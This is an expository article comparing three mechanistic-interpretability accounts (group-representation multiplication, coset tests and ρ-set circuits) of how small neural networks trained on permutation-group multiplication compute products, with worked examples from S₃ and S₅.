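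Their main example uses H₁, the permutations in S₅ that leave object 1 in place, and H₅, those that leave object 5 in place. Both subgroups are copies of S₄ with 24 elements and five cosets. The right coset of H₁ that contains x shows which object x sends to 1. The left coset of H₅ that contains y shows where y sends 5. In the product xy, y acts first. So xy sends 5 to 1 exactly when y sends 5 to the object that x then sends to 1. The permutations that send 5 to 1 form a coset of both subgroups, a right coset of H₁ and a left coset of H₅. (The paper labels objects and positions the other way round and describes this coset as σ(1) = 5.)

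The neuron's left input takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 on the five right cosets of H₁, and its right input takes the same values with opposite signs on the matching left cosets of H₅. The table gives the sum of the two inputs for every pair of cosets.

| | y sends 5 to 1 (−4) | y sends 5 to 2 (−2) | y sends 5 to 3 (0) | y sends 5 to 4 (2) | y sends 5 to 5 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sends 1 to 1 (4) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
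| x sends 2 to 1 (2) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x sends 3 to 1 (0) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| x sends 4 to 1 (−2) | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| x sends 5 to 1 (−4) | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

If x sends object j to 1 and y sends 5 to i, the sum is 2(i − j). Each of the 25 combinations of i and j covers 24 × 24 = 576 of the 14,400 input pairs. In the five combinations where i = j, the inputs cancel and the product lies in the shared coset. The neuron activates in the ten combinations where i > j. In the ten where i < j, the sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero.

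So an activation proves that the product is outside the shared coset, but silence proves little. The neuron is silent in 15 combinations, and the product lies in the shared coset in only five of them. Silence therefore raises the probability that xy sends 5 to 1 from one in five to one in three. Stander and colleagues argue that further neurons have to make up for the lost information. With L and R for the left and right inputs, they give the example of a partner neuron with both signs reversed:

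ReLU(L + R) + ReLU(−L − R) = |L + R|

This sum is zero only if the product lies in the shared coset, and at least 2 otherwise.

Trained networks use between one and fifteen neurons to test for a single coset, with a median of around four. To study this redundancy, Stander and colleagues looked at four neurons that all test for H₁ itself, on inputs whose product lies outside H₁. One neuron alone changed the logits of many elements inside and outside H₁ by similar amounts, but with all four neurons, the changes for elements inside H₁ barely overlapped with those for elements outside it. Neurons that test for the same coset also have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81.

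The same construction works for any subgroup H and any conjugate subgroup K that shares a coset with it. For each right coset Hx, there is exactly one left coset yK such that every product of their elements lies in the shared coset. With any other left coset of K, none of the products do. This is because the products of Hx and yK form the double coset HxyK, and two double cosets are either identical or disjoint. For H₁ and H₅, whether the two cosets match is the only information they give a neuron about the product, since a pair that doesn't match can produce any of the 96 permutations outside the shared coset.

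### Identifying the product by elimination

For any i and j from 1 to 5, the permutations in S₅ that send object j to position i form a coset, which gives 25 possible tests. Each test uses right cosets of Hᵢ for the left input and left cosets of Hⱼ for the right input. A circuit of several neurons can carry out each test, activating when the product does not send object j to position i.

Suppose the product reverses the order of the five objects, so that 1 goes to 5, 2 goes to 4 and 3 stays in place. For object 3, the circuits for positions 1, 2, 4 and 5 activate, and the circuit for position 3 does not. The other objects work the same way, so 20 of the 25 circuits activate. The five inactive circuits completely specify the permutation.

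The unembedding turns these tests into logits. When a circuit activates, it lowers the logits of the 24 permutations in its coset relative to the other 96. The correct product belongs to none of the 20 excluded cosets, while a wrong candidate that sends k of the five objects to the same places as the product belongs to 5 − k of them. The closest candidates differ from the product by one swap, so they match it on three objects and fail two tests. If every test has equal weight, each candidate's score is its standard character minus 4. Elimination by cosets would also produce the character pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found in the logits, so this pattern alone isn't enough to decide between the accounts.

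The argument also works for subgroups other than the copies of S₄. According to Stander and colleagues, the cosets of any subgroup of S₅ except A₅ and, trivially, S₅ itself can identify the product in this way. Their networks used several kinds of subgroup, often in combination, and every network used copies of S₄.

Groups without suitable subgroups, such as C₁₁₃, need a different explanation. Because 113 is prime, the only subgroups of C₁₁₃ are {0} and the whole group. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that networks trained on modular addition rely on approximate cosets. Its starting hypothesis was that networks would use exact cosets when the modulus is composite, since such cosets then exist. Instead, the networks often learned only one frequency that matched exact cosets, along with others that did not, and the neurons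 for the two kinds of frequency showed no meaningful difference. The proposal extends the coset account to cyclic groups by relaxing its central idea from exact cosets to approximate ones.

### How the cosets came to light

Like Chughtai and colleagues, Stander and colleagues started with the group Fourier transform. Individual neurons concentrated on single irreps, much like pure sine waves in the cyclic case. This didn't show them what a neuron computes, and they report many dead ends before finding a mechanism.

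The insight came from a histogram of one neuron's left pre-activations, the values it receives for each of the 120 possible left inputs x. These values formed six narrow clusters, one for each coset of the Frobenius group F₂₀, a subgroup with 20 elements. If the five objects are numbered from 0 to 4, F₂₀ consists of the permutations n → an + b modulo 5 with a nonzero.

To check whether other neurons behaved in the same way, they defined a measure of how strongly a function f on the group concentrates on the cosets of a subgroup H:

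C_H(f) = ( Σ Var[f on gH] ) / Var[f], with the sum running over all cosets gH

The measure is zero if f is constant on every coset. For a neuron's left input, the relevant cosets are right cosets Hg. The formula sums the variances within the cosets instead of averaging them, so C_H can be greater than 1. With k cosets of equal size, it ranges from 0 to k. The same value therefore means different things for different subgroups. When C_H is 1, the cosets account for a fraction 1 − 1/k of the variance, which is 80% for a copy of S₄ but only 50% for A₅. Wu and colleagues later used the average variance within cosets, which gives a ratio between 0 and 1.

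For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched for the subgroup with the lowest C_H. S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, few enough to try them all. The method becomes impractical for larger groups, since S₁₀ has almost 30 million subgroups.

The search for the lowest C_H is informative only if it leaves out the subgroup {e}, because each coset of {e} contains one element and C_H is therefore zero for every function. For the whole group, C_H is always exactly 1. A function that is constant on the cosets of H is also constant on the cosets of every subgroup of H, so several subgroups can fit a neuron equally well. Wu and colleagues therefore chose the largest subgroup for which their averaged ratio was below 0.01.

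But chance can't explain low values. For 120 random numbers, C_H would be about 2 for A₅ and higher for the other subgroups between {e} and the whole group. Across the 128 networks trained on S₅ and the 100 trained on S₆, the lowest C_H was below 1 for more than 99.2% of the hidden neurons, and below 10⁻⁶ for most of those neurons. Wu and colleagues also found coset concentration in all the networks they examined. Together, these results are strong evidence that coset structure is a regular feature of these weights, whatever the network does with it.

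### One neuron during training

Stander and colleagues followed an F₂₀ neuron as this structure formed. After 100,000 training steps, its left pre-activations had a variance of 5.23 and a C_H of 2.96. Since F₂₀ has six cosets, the average variance within a coset was still about half the total. The values for one coset already stood out as strongly negative, but those for the other five were less cleanly separated.

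By step 130,000, the variance had risen to 9.06 and C_H had fallen below 10⁻⁵. The neuron's values had spread further apart overall but become almost identical within each coset. The values changed little after that.

The same transition occurs across whole networks. In one S₅ network that Stander and colleagues present as typical, the median of the neurons' lowest C_H values dropped rapidly from about 1 to almost zero as the loss on unseen pairs neared its final low level. Other networks made this transition at different times. The timing links coset structure to generalization, but it doesn't show that the network needs the coset neurons to answer correctly.

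### Removing neurons

Stander and colleagues tested this by removing neurons according to their lowest C_H and measuring the remaining network's accuracy. They first removed every neuron whose lowest C_H was 1 or more. Of the 128 S₅ networks, 126 kept the same accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because there were hardly any such neurons to remove. Fewer than 0.8% of all neurons had a value of 1 or more. Even if all of them were in the S₅ networks, they would make up fewer than three of the 128 neurons per network. Stricter thresholds provide a better test.

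| Remove neurons with a lowest C_H of at least | Neurons removed in the median S₅ network | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 24 of 128 | still 100% in at least three-quarters of the networks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 42 of 128 | still 100% in the median network, but many others collapse |

At the threshold of 10⁻⁵, the remaining neurons are almost exactly constant on cosets, and in most networks they are enough to solve the task. Many of the neurons removed at 10⁻⁷ are still nearly constant on cosets, so the collapse there is not evidence against this account. The F₂₀ neuron described above is close to these thresholds.

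A second version of the paper reports a different pair of ablations, which selected neurons by how much of their weight is on a single irrep. Keeping only the neurons with more than 90% of their weight on one irrep left average accuracy at 98.2% in S₅ over 107 runs and 100% in S₆ over 24 runs. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy to 8% in S₅ and 4% in S₆. Since the neurons were selected by irrep, these results support the first account as much as the second.

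The ablations show which neurons matter, but not how the network uses their outputs. Stander and colleagues therefore also altered the signs, embeddings and activation functions of trained networks. These causal interventions persuaded them that they had understood the mechanism.

### What the account leaves open

Wu and colleagues accept that the neurons concentrate on cosets, but argue that this description doesn't determine what the network computes. First, it doesn't specify which values a neuron assigns to the cosets. In the example with H₁ and H₅, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 work well, but the inputs would cancel on the shared coset for any five numbers, as long as the right input has the matching numbers with opposite signs.

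Some sets of values would work poorly. With the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the sum would be zero in 17 of the 25 combinations, and in 12 of these the product would lie outside the shared coset. Such a neuron is constant on cosets, and its sum is zero whenever the product lies in the shared coset, but its sum is also zero for most products outside it. Coset concentration therefore can't explain by itself why a network performs well. Performance also depends on which values the network has learned and how the values of different neurons combine.

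The choice of values also affects which irreps appear in the weights. For A₅, F₂₀ and the copies of S₄, the function that marks membership in the subgroup consists of a constant and a single irrep, so neurons that test for their cosets concentrate on that irrep. Other subgroups lack this property. For S₃ × S₂, which has 12 elements, the non-constant part of the membership function is 55.6% standard irrep and 44.4% a five-dimensional irrep. Yet Stander and colleagues found that neurons for such subgroups also concentrate on one irrep, because their coset values cancel the others. They could not explain this but suspected that it was related to how training maximizes the margin between right and wrong answers.

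The account also leaves the output weights underdetermined, since many sets of weights for the 120 elements are lower inside a neuron's coset than outside it. It also omits the output bias, the constant w_b(z) that the network adds to each logit, which Wu and colleagues found to be large in practice. Networks they trained without this bias were similar in other respects, but the missing constants reappeared as a uniform addition to the output weights.

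Wu and colleagues also worked out a set of extra conditions under which the coset circuit would provably give the right answer for every pair:

- The output bias is zero.
- Each neuron has the same output weight for all elements outside its coset, and lower weights for those inside.
- For enough cosets to identify every element by elimination, the neurons assigned to a coset produce a positive total activation whenever the product lies outside it.

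The proof compares the logit of xy with that of any wrong candidate z. A neuron activates only if xy lies outside its coset, so it raises the logit of xy at least as much as that of z. At least one coset with reliable neurons contains z but not xy, and these neurons raise the logit of xy more than that of z. The partner neurons of opposite sign help to meet the third condition, because a single neuron like the one in the H₁ and H₅ example does not activate for 10 of the 20 combinations whose product lies outside the coset.

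Stander and colleagues did not examine how closely their networks meet these conditions, and the networks Wu and colleagues trained do not meet them closely.

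## Third account: the representation permutes a small set of vectors

In the first account, a neuron's weights combine the matrix entries of a single irrep, and in the second, they are nearly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues found both properties in every network they examined, but neither property determines how more than a hundred neurons together pick out the product. So they looked at which combination of matrix entries each neuron uses. In about half of their networks, these combinations involved a small set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute, with at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. For the standard irrep of S₅, this structure is enough to work out by hand what the neurons compute.

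*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, presented the result as a unification of the two older accounts. The version published in 2025 describes it as a step towards unification. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), a theoretical study of networks that multiply several group elements in a row, credits Wu and colleagues with the full unification.

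### Sets of vectors that an irrep permutes

For an irrep ρ, a ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrix ρ(g) permutes for every group element g. The term comes from Wu and colleagues. For example, the six matrices of the two-dimensional irrep of S₃ are the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. They permute the triangle's three corners, so the corners form a ρ-set.

S₄ has a three-dimensional irrep whose 24 matrices are the rotations and reflections of a regular tetrahedron. They permute its four corners in every possible way. A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects, has a three-dimensional irrep made up of the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, which permute its 12 corners. Wu and colleagues plotted the vectors they found in the weights of trained networks. The vectors formed a tetrahedron in a network trained on S₄ and an icosahedron in networks trained on A₅.

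The standard irrep of S₅ is four-dimensional, so its ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors is harder to picture. These are the coordinate vectors of five-dimensional space with the part along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) removed from each. The first is (⅘, −⅕, −⅕, −⅕, −⅕), the second has the ⅘ in the second position, and so on. Permuting the five objects permutes these vectors in the same way. The angle between any two is about 104°, compared with 109° for the tetrahedron and 120° for the triangle.

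Every irrep has ρ-sets, because applying all its matrices ρ(g) to any vector b produces one. For a typical vector in the standard irrep of S₅, the set has 120 vectors, one for each group element. It is smaller only if a matrix other than the identity leaves b unchanged. The group elements whose matrices leave b unchanged form a subgroup, the stabilizer of b. Cosets appear in the third account because all elements g in the same left coset of the stabilizer give the same vector ρ(g)b, and the set has one vector for each coset. For the five vectors of S₅, the stabilizers are the copies of S₄ that leave one object in place.

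### Finding the structure in the weights

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, each with 128 hidden neurons and the same training set, 40% the size of the full multiplication table. They replaced the AdamW training method of the earlier studies with the related method Adam, which produced grokking in roughly a tenth of the training time without any significant difference in the final networks. They then analysed the weights in seven steps:

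1. They assigned each neuron to an irrep if that irrep's matrix entries explained nearly all the variance of its left, right and output weights (more than 90%, for example). A least-squares fit then gave three d×d matrices A, B and C such that the left weights are approximately tr(ρ(x)A), the right weights tr(ρ(y)B) and the output weights tr(ρ(z)C).
2. They found that C is approximately a positive multiple of the product BA. They had guessed this relation from a similar one in networks that perform modular addition.
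3. They found that all three matrices have approximately rank one, and that A and B are about equally large. Up to scale, A is therefore abᵀ and B is cdᵀ, where a, b, c and d are vectors of length d, the dimension of the irrep.
4. They found that the vectors a and d of a neuron are nearly the same.
5. They compared neurons assigned to the same irrep and found that a is also nearly the same for all of them.
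6. They grouped the remaining vectors b and c with a standard clustering algorithm. Each kind formed tight clusters, and the centres of the c clusters were the negatives of the centres of the b clusters. In the simplest case, every b cluster occurred together with every c cluster, and the neurons for each combination had the same total weight.
7. They applied the matrices ρ(x) to the cluster centres and found that each centre landed close to another one. The centres therefore form a ρ-set.

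Chughtai and colleagues had already found the single irrep in the first step. For the standard irrep, each fit in that step estimates 16 numbers from 120 weights, so a close fit is meaningful. But the fit doesn't restrict the rank of the resulting 4×4 matrix, which can be anything from zero to four. The third step reduces each input matrix to two directions and a scale, and the later steps show that the neurons share most of these directions.

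In some networks, the vectors for one irrep split into several ρ-sets, each with its own full set of pairs. Wu and colleagues automated the analysis, and the clustering was its most fragile step, so they ran the clustering several times for each network.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives theoretical support for the first four steps by proving a matching result for networks that square their neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU. When the initial outputs are small and training uses the whole multiplication table, an approximation of the training process almost surely drives each neuron to a single irrep, or to an irrep and its complex conjugate. The neuron's coefficient matrices have rank one, and its output matrix is a positive multiple of BA. The theorem's other relations between the matrices imply that a and d point in the same direction.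 But the theorem describes each neuron separately, so it doesn't show that different neurons share the same a or that their remaining vectors form a ρ-set.

All the irreps of S₅ are real. For irreps that require complex numbers, Wu and colleagues doubled the dimension to make the matrices real, and in preliminary experiments they found coefficient matrices of rank two. For quaternionic irreps, a third type, the rank was four. They suspect that in the complex case the network uses the same algorithm with complex vectors and keeps only the real part.

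### The circuit

The seven steps give a simple form for each neuron. Up to scale, a neuron belonging to the pair (b, b′) has the following weights:

- left input: bᵀρ(x)a
- right input: −aᵀρ(y)b′
- output weight for z: −bᵀρ(z)b′

Here b and b′ are vectors in the ρ-set, possibly the same one, and a is the vector that all the neurons share. Adding up the neurons for all pairs gives the circuit's contribution to the logit of z:

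f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{b, b′} bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[ bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′ ]

A ρ-set with k vectors requires k² neurons, one for each pair of vectors, which is 25 for the five vectors of S₅. Networks often have several neurons for the same pair, but the combined weight of those neurons is the same for every pair. A network usually contains several circuits, with different irreps or different ρ-sets, and adds their contributions.

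The formula greatly simplifies the description of the circuit. In S₅, 25 neurons have 9,000 weights. Once the irrep and its five vectors are known, the four coordinates of a determine the circuit's entire contribution to the logits, since the length of a can also absorb the overall scale.

### Why the circuit multiplies permutations

We can check the circuit for the standard irrep of Sₙ by writing out the coordinates. Let bᵢ be the vector for object i, constructed from a coordinate vector as above. The shared vector a has n entries that sum to zero, and a(k) is the entry for object k.

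The neuron for the pair (bᵢ, bⱼ) has left input a(x⁻¹(i)), where x⁻¹(i) is the object that x sends to i, and right input −a(y(j)). Its output weight is 1/n − 1 for every z that sends j to i, and 1/n for every other z. When the neuron activates, it therefore lowers the logits of the permutations that send j to i relative to all others.

Stander and colleagues had described this kind of neuron. Their example from S₅, which tests whether the product sends 5 to 1, is the neuron for the pair (b₁, b₅) with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). The third account adds that the other 24 pairs have neurons too, and all of them use the same five numbers.

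A candidate z sends each object j to exactly one position z(j), so n of the n² pairs count against it. Adding up the output weights gives

logit(z | x, y) = K − Σⱼ ReLU[ a(x⁻¹z(j)) − a(y(j)) ]

The constant K comes from the 1/n in the output weights. It is the same for every x, y and z, so it doesn't affect which answer has the highest logit. The sum is a penalty on the candidate z.

If z = xy, then x⁻¹z(j) = y(j) for every object j. All the differences are zero, and so is the penalty.

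For any other z, let j run through all n objects. Then x⁻¹z(j) takes each value from 1 to n once, and so does y(j). The first terms in the brackets are therefore the entries of a in some order, and the second terms are the same entries in another order. So the differences add up to zero, and the positive ones have the same total as the negative ones. The ReLU keeps only the positive ones, which make up half of the total absolute size:

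penalty(z) = ½ Σⱼ | a(x⁻¹z(j)) − a(y(j)) |

This is zero only if every difference is zero. If the entries of a are all distinct, that requires x⁻¹z(j) = y(j) for every j, which means z = xy. The correct product then has a strictly higher logit than every other candidate, for every pair of inputs.

Wu and colleagues prove that no wrong answer can score higher than the correct one, whatever a is. But if a has repeated entries, some wrong answers tie with the correct one. For example, if the entries of a were 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1 in S₅, the correct answer would tie with 23 others.

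The calculation also shows that, for a vector a of a given length, evenly spaced entries give the correct answer the largest lead. The lead equals the smallest gap between two entries of a, because exchanging the two objects with the closest values gives the smallest penalty. The coset account did not specify the values, although those in Stander and colleagues' example are evenly spaced.

The circuit also works without the partner neurons of opposite sign that the coset account required, because it doesn't need every neuron to detect every product outside its coset. For a wrong candidate z, the n differences add to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive. The corresponding neuron activates and lowers the logit of z.

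The derivation applies to any ρ-set whose permutation matrices split into only ρ and the trivial representation. That includes the tetrahedron of S₄ and a set of six vectors that one of the five-dimensional irreps of S₅ permutes. In the second case, a has six entries and the circuit has 36 pairs. Wu and colleagues have no general proof for other ρ-sets, such as the icosahedron.

### A worked example in S₃

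The smallest faithful ρ-set for S₃ has three vectors, so the circuit has nine neurons. Let a = (1, 0, −1), and take the inputs from the first account's example, x = (12) and y = (23), whose product is (123). The table shows each neuron's activation after the ReLU, with its left and right inputs in brackets.

| | j = 1 (−1) | j = 2 (1) | j = 3 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| i = 2 (1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
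| i = 3 (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three neurons activate. They penalise candidates that send 2 to 1, leave 2 in place, or send 3 to 2. The correct product, which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, is the only permutation that avoids all three penalties.

| Candidate z | x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (123) | the identity | 0 |
| (12) | (23), a neighbouring swap | 1 |
| (23) | (12), a neighbouring swap | 1 |
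| (13) | (13), the outer swap | 2 |
| e | (123), a rotation | 2 |
| (132) | (132), a rotation | 2 |

The constant K is 4/3 here, so the logits range from 4/3 for the correct answer to −2/3. Other inputs activate different neurons, but the penalty for each value of x⁻¹zy⁻¹ stays the same. The penalty is 0 for the identity, 1 for (12) and (23), which swap objects with neighbouring values in a, and 2 for the remaining three elements.

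These scores differ from those GCR predicts. A character has the same value at all three swaps, whereas the circuit penalises the outer swap twice as much as the other two. In this example, the character of the two-dimensional irrep explains 80% of the variance of the circuit's logits. For the five-vector circuit in S₅ with evenly spaced entries of a, the formula shows that the standard character explains 53%, and no other choice of a raises this above about 57%. Chughtai and colleagues attributed logits that only partly follow the characters to imperfect multiplication, but such logits can also come from a circuit that works exactly as the third account describes.

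### One pattern of scores for every input

The S₃ penalties depend on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, and every exact ρ-set circuit has it. Because ρ(x) permutes the set, a sum over all vectors b is also a sum over all vectors ρ(x)b, just in a different order. One can therefore replace b by ρ(x)b in the circuit's formula, and likewise b′ by ρ(y⁻¹)b′. The inputs then cancel inside the ReLU:

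f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{b, b′} bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[ aᵀ(b − b′) ]

In this form, the activations are fixed numbers, and x, y and z appear only in the product x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy.

Replacing x by gx and y by yh changes the correct answer from xy to gxyh. If the network is bi-equivariant, the score that z had for the old inputs becomes the score of gzh for the new ones. In S₅, the same 120 scores therefore occur for each of the 14,400 input pairs, but they are assigned to different candidates. If such a network is right for one pair, it is right for all of them, by the same margin. The architecture doesn't force a network to be bi-equivariant, since each weight function could be any list of 120 numbers.

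This form of the circuit also suggests why ρ-sets outside the proof may work. At the correct answer, ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) is the identity matrix, so the factor in front of the ReLU is bᵀb′. This factor is largest when b = b′, but the ReLU is zero there. Since the whole sum has a minus sign, the terms that would have lowered the correct answer's score the most contribute nothing. Wu and colleagues present this as a heuristic argument because it doesn't rule out a wrong answer scoring even higher.

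GCR is also bi-equivariant, because χ(xyz⁻¹) equals the trace of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) for a real irrep. Both algorithms score each candidate z with a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹). In GCR the weights are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while in the ρ-set circuit a and the set of vectors determine them. The ρ-set circuit can compute its scores with one ReLU per neuron, and the first account had no comparable construction for the standard irrep.

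Wu and colleagues also tested the circuit by replacing trained weights with the exact values from the formula. In the S₅ networks with no known departure from the account, the full replacement lowered the loss every time. Replacing the weights would probably have raised the loss if the formula had missed something these networks rely on, so the result is good evidence that the remaining differences between the trained weights and the formula are imperfections. This evidence covers only networks that Wu and colleagues had already found to fit the account.

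### A cheaper circuit for the sign

The sign irrep has a ρ-set with two elements, +1 and −1, so the general formula would require neurons for four pairs. Wu and colleagues found that two neurons and the output bias are enough. With s, t and u for the signs of x, y and z, the circuit is

u − u · ReLU(s − t) − u · ReLU(t − s) = stu

The two ReLU terms add up to |s − t|, which equals 1 − st because s and t are each +1 or −1. The neurons therefore contribute −u + stu. The term −u would favour odd answers whatever the inputs are, but the bias cancels it by adding u. This leaves stu, the sign of x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is +1 when z has the same parity as xy and −1 otherwise.

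These are the two sign neurons of the coset account. Chughtai and colleagues' four-neuron circuit also uses a second pair, ReLU(s + t) and ReLU(−s − t), which activates when the signs agree. Wu and colleagues found that networks can mix the two pairs in different proportions. If the pair for equal signs has total weight c₊ and the pair for unequal signs c₋, the result is correct as long as the bias for z is (c₋ − c₊)u. No bias is needed when c₊ = c₋, and setting c₊ = 0 gives the two-neuron circuit.

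The learned biases approximately followed this formula, which explains a part of the network that the coset account had left out. The trick depends on the inputs having only two possible values. For higher-dimensional irreps, the networks that fit the account use the full sum over pairs.

The sign circuit complements the five-vector circuit in S₅. With evenly spaced entries of a, the wrong answers with the smallest penalty all differ from the correct one by a swap, so they have the opposite parity. The sign circuit lowers their logits relative to the correct one, and with enough weight it doubles the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor.

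### Networks that depart from the account

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained on S₅. They found that many of the others depart from the circuit, either because the vector a differs between neurons or because some pairs (b, b′) have no neuron.

If a differs between neurons, the inputs no longer cancel inside the ReLU, so the proof of bi-equivariance fails. For the standard irrep of Sₙ, the penalty formula still gives the correct answer no penalty if each neuron uses its own vector a for both inputs, because x⁻¹z(j) still equals y(j) for every j. But the differences for a wrong answer now come from several lists of numbers and need not add up to zero. They can all be negative, in which case the ReLU removes them and the wrong answer ties with the correct one. Other neurons, or circuits for other irreps, would then have to break the tie.

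Among the 100 networks, Wu and colleagues found that those in which a varied tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. They conclude that these networks probably settled by chance into a worse solution. The correlation fits that explanation, since training penalises both the loss and large weights, but it doesn't show how the networks reached that solution. Even in these networks, the different vectors a all lay in a two-dimensional subspace, a pattern that Wu and colleagues can't fully explain.

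Wu and colleagues also suggest why most networks might end up with a shared a, though they call the explanation heuristic. A shared a makes the network bi-equivariant, which gives the correct answer the same lead for every pair of inputs. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the lead must be uniform when the smallest lead is as large as possible for the size of the weights, and networks trained with very weak weight decay tend towards such solutions. However, a shared a is only one way to achieve a uniform lead.

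The main S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues doesn't fit the simplest version of the account either. Even if the standard irrep produced everything in the network's logits apart from the sign character, the standard character would make up 79% of that irrep's contribution. A single five-vector circuit can reach at most 57%. The network must contain something else, perhaps several vectors a or a larger ρ-set.

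When pairs are missing, the circuit loses some of its penalties. In the S₃ example, suppose the neuron for i = 2 and j = 2 is absent. For x = (12) and y = (23), nothing then penalises a candidate for leaving object 2 in place, so e and (13) tie with the correct answer. For x = y = e, the missing neuron would have been inactive, so the correct answer keeps its lead of 1. Because the network's performance now depends on the inputs, checking one input pair is no longer enough.

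Wu and colleagues speculate that such networks approximate the sum over all pairs using a sample of its terms, as one can estimate an integral from a limited number of points. Other researchers had found that networks trained on modular addition use their ReLU neurons in this way. The idea remains untested for non-abelian groups.

Missing pairs are more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. A full circuit for the icosahedron of A₅ requires 12² = 144 neurons, more than the 128 in the networks for S₅, although A₅ has only half as many elements. Wu and colleagues gave their A₅ networks 256 neurons and reduced the weight decay, but neither change significantly affected the number of networks with missing pairs, so a shortage of neurons is probably not the whole explanation. The structure of individual neurons was more robust. In every group with real irreps that they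 examined, the matrices were rank one, the relation between C and BA held, and a matched d.

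## Does the hidden layer multiply matrices?

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the hidden layer receives ρ(x) and ρ(y) and computes their product ρ(xy). Stander and colleagues recreated the setup for S₅ and S₆ and found no evidence of this multiplication, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. They also reviewed the evidence for GCR from the logits, embeddings, hidden layer and ablations. They concluded that most of it was equally consistent with coset circuits, and they couldn't replicate the rest.

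### Logits that follow the characters

Under GCR, the logits should be sums of characters, and in the main S₅ network they largely are. Stander and colleagues reply that coset tests would produce the same pattern. Each test lowers the logits of candidates in an excluded coset, so a candidate's logit is higher the more cosets it shares with xy, and the number of shared cosets is closely related to a character.

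Suppose there is one test for each left coset of a subgroup H and of its conjugates. The elements xy and z lie in the same left coset of a subgroup K exactly when K contains z⁻¹xy, so the number of cosets they share is the number of conjugates of H that contain z⁻¹xy. This number depends only on the conjugacy class of z⁻¹xy, as the value of a character does.

Stander and colleagues proved that the function marking a coset of H involves only the irreps contained in the matrices that permute the cosets of H. For a copy of S₄ or F₂₀ in S₅, these are the trivial irrep and one other. The number of shared cosets must then be a constant plus a multiple of the other irrep's character. The correlation is therefore perfect, as it is for the 25 tests based on the copies of S₄.

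The correlation can be high even if the tests don't count equally. In the S₃ example of the ρ-set circuit, the penalty for each candidate z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The table compares the negated penalties with the character of the two-dimensional irrep.

| x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Negated penalty | Character |
|---|---|---|
| identity | 0 | 2 |
| (12) | −1 | 0 |
| (23) | −1 | 0 |
| (13) | −2 | 0 |
| (123) | −2 | −1 |
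| (132) | −2 | −1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 4/√20, or about 0.89. Someone who looked only at the logits would find a strong match with the character, although no neuron in the circuit multiplies matrices. Apart from a constant, the character is the number of objects that x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves in place, and the circuit's score is the same count excluding object 2.

A correlation with characters is therefore weak evidence for GCR. Differences between elements of the same conjugacy class, such as the three swaps, are more informative, because exact GCR would produce none.

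### What the embeddings look up

Chughtai and colleagues described the embeddings and the unembedding as lookup tables for irrep matrices. Stander and colleagues found such a table only for the sign irrep. They also found that the weights concentrate on particular irreps, but attributed this to the cosets. Wu and colleagues later confirmed the concentration in all the networks they examined.

The teams agree on the measurement but disagree about what it means. The measurement shows that every column of the table is some combination of matrix entries, but the columns could all be combinations of a few quantities, so the table need not contain the whole matrix.

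In an exact ρ-set circuit, every neuron's left input has the form bᵀρ(x)a with the same vector a, so the left inputs depend on x only through the vector ρ(x)a. For the standard irrep of S₅, this vector has 4 coordinates, while the matrix ρ(x) has 16 entries. The right inputs likewise depend on y only through the vector ρ(y⁻¹)a. The hidden layer therefore never receives the two matrices that it would multiply under GCR. If the entries of a are all different, ρ(x)a is still enough to identify x, because it is the list a with its entries rearranged by x.

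The main network may contain more than this. Chughtai and colleagues report that its embeddings have rank 17, with one dimension for the sign irrep and 16 for the standard one. If the standard part fills all 16 dimensions, the neurons must use at least four independent vectors a, and the embeddings contain every entry of the standard matrices. Each neuron would still receive only one number from each input.

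### The product matrix in the hidden layer

Chughtai and colleagues could recover the standard matrix of xy almost exactly from the hidden activations, while Stander and colleagues did not find any matrix multiplication. A simple calculation shows that both results can be right, although they seem to conflict.

The neuron that tests whether xy sends 5 to 1 has the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Each possible product comes from 120 input pairs. If the product sends 5 to 1, the neuron's activation is 0 for all 120 pairs. For any other product, its activation averages 2 over the 120 pairs.

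The part of the activation that depends only on xy thus perfectly indicates where xy sends object 5, and up to a constant and a scale it equals one entry of the 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones that represents xy. The neurons for all 25 pairs supply all 25 entries, and a change of coordinates turns these into the 4×4 standard matrix. One could therefore recover ρ(xy) from a network whose neurons only add two numbers and set negative sums to zero.

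The same neuron also explains why ρ(xy) makes up a surprisingly small share of the activations. The table compares how much of the neuron's variance depends on x alone, y alone and xy alone with the measurements for the main network's standard neurons.

| Part of the variance | Coset neuron (calculated) | Main network (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| x alone | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| y alone | 38.8% | 37.1% |
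| xy alone | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| Remainder | 10.6% | 12.1% |

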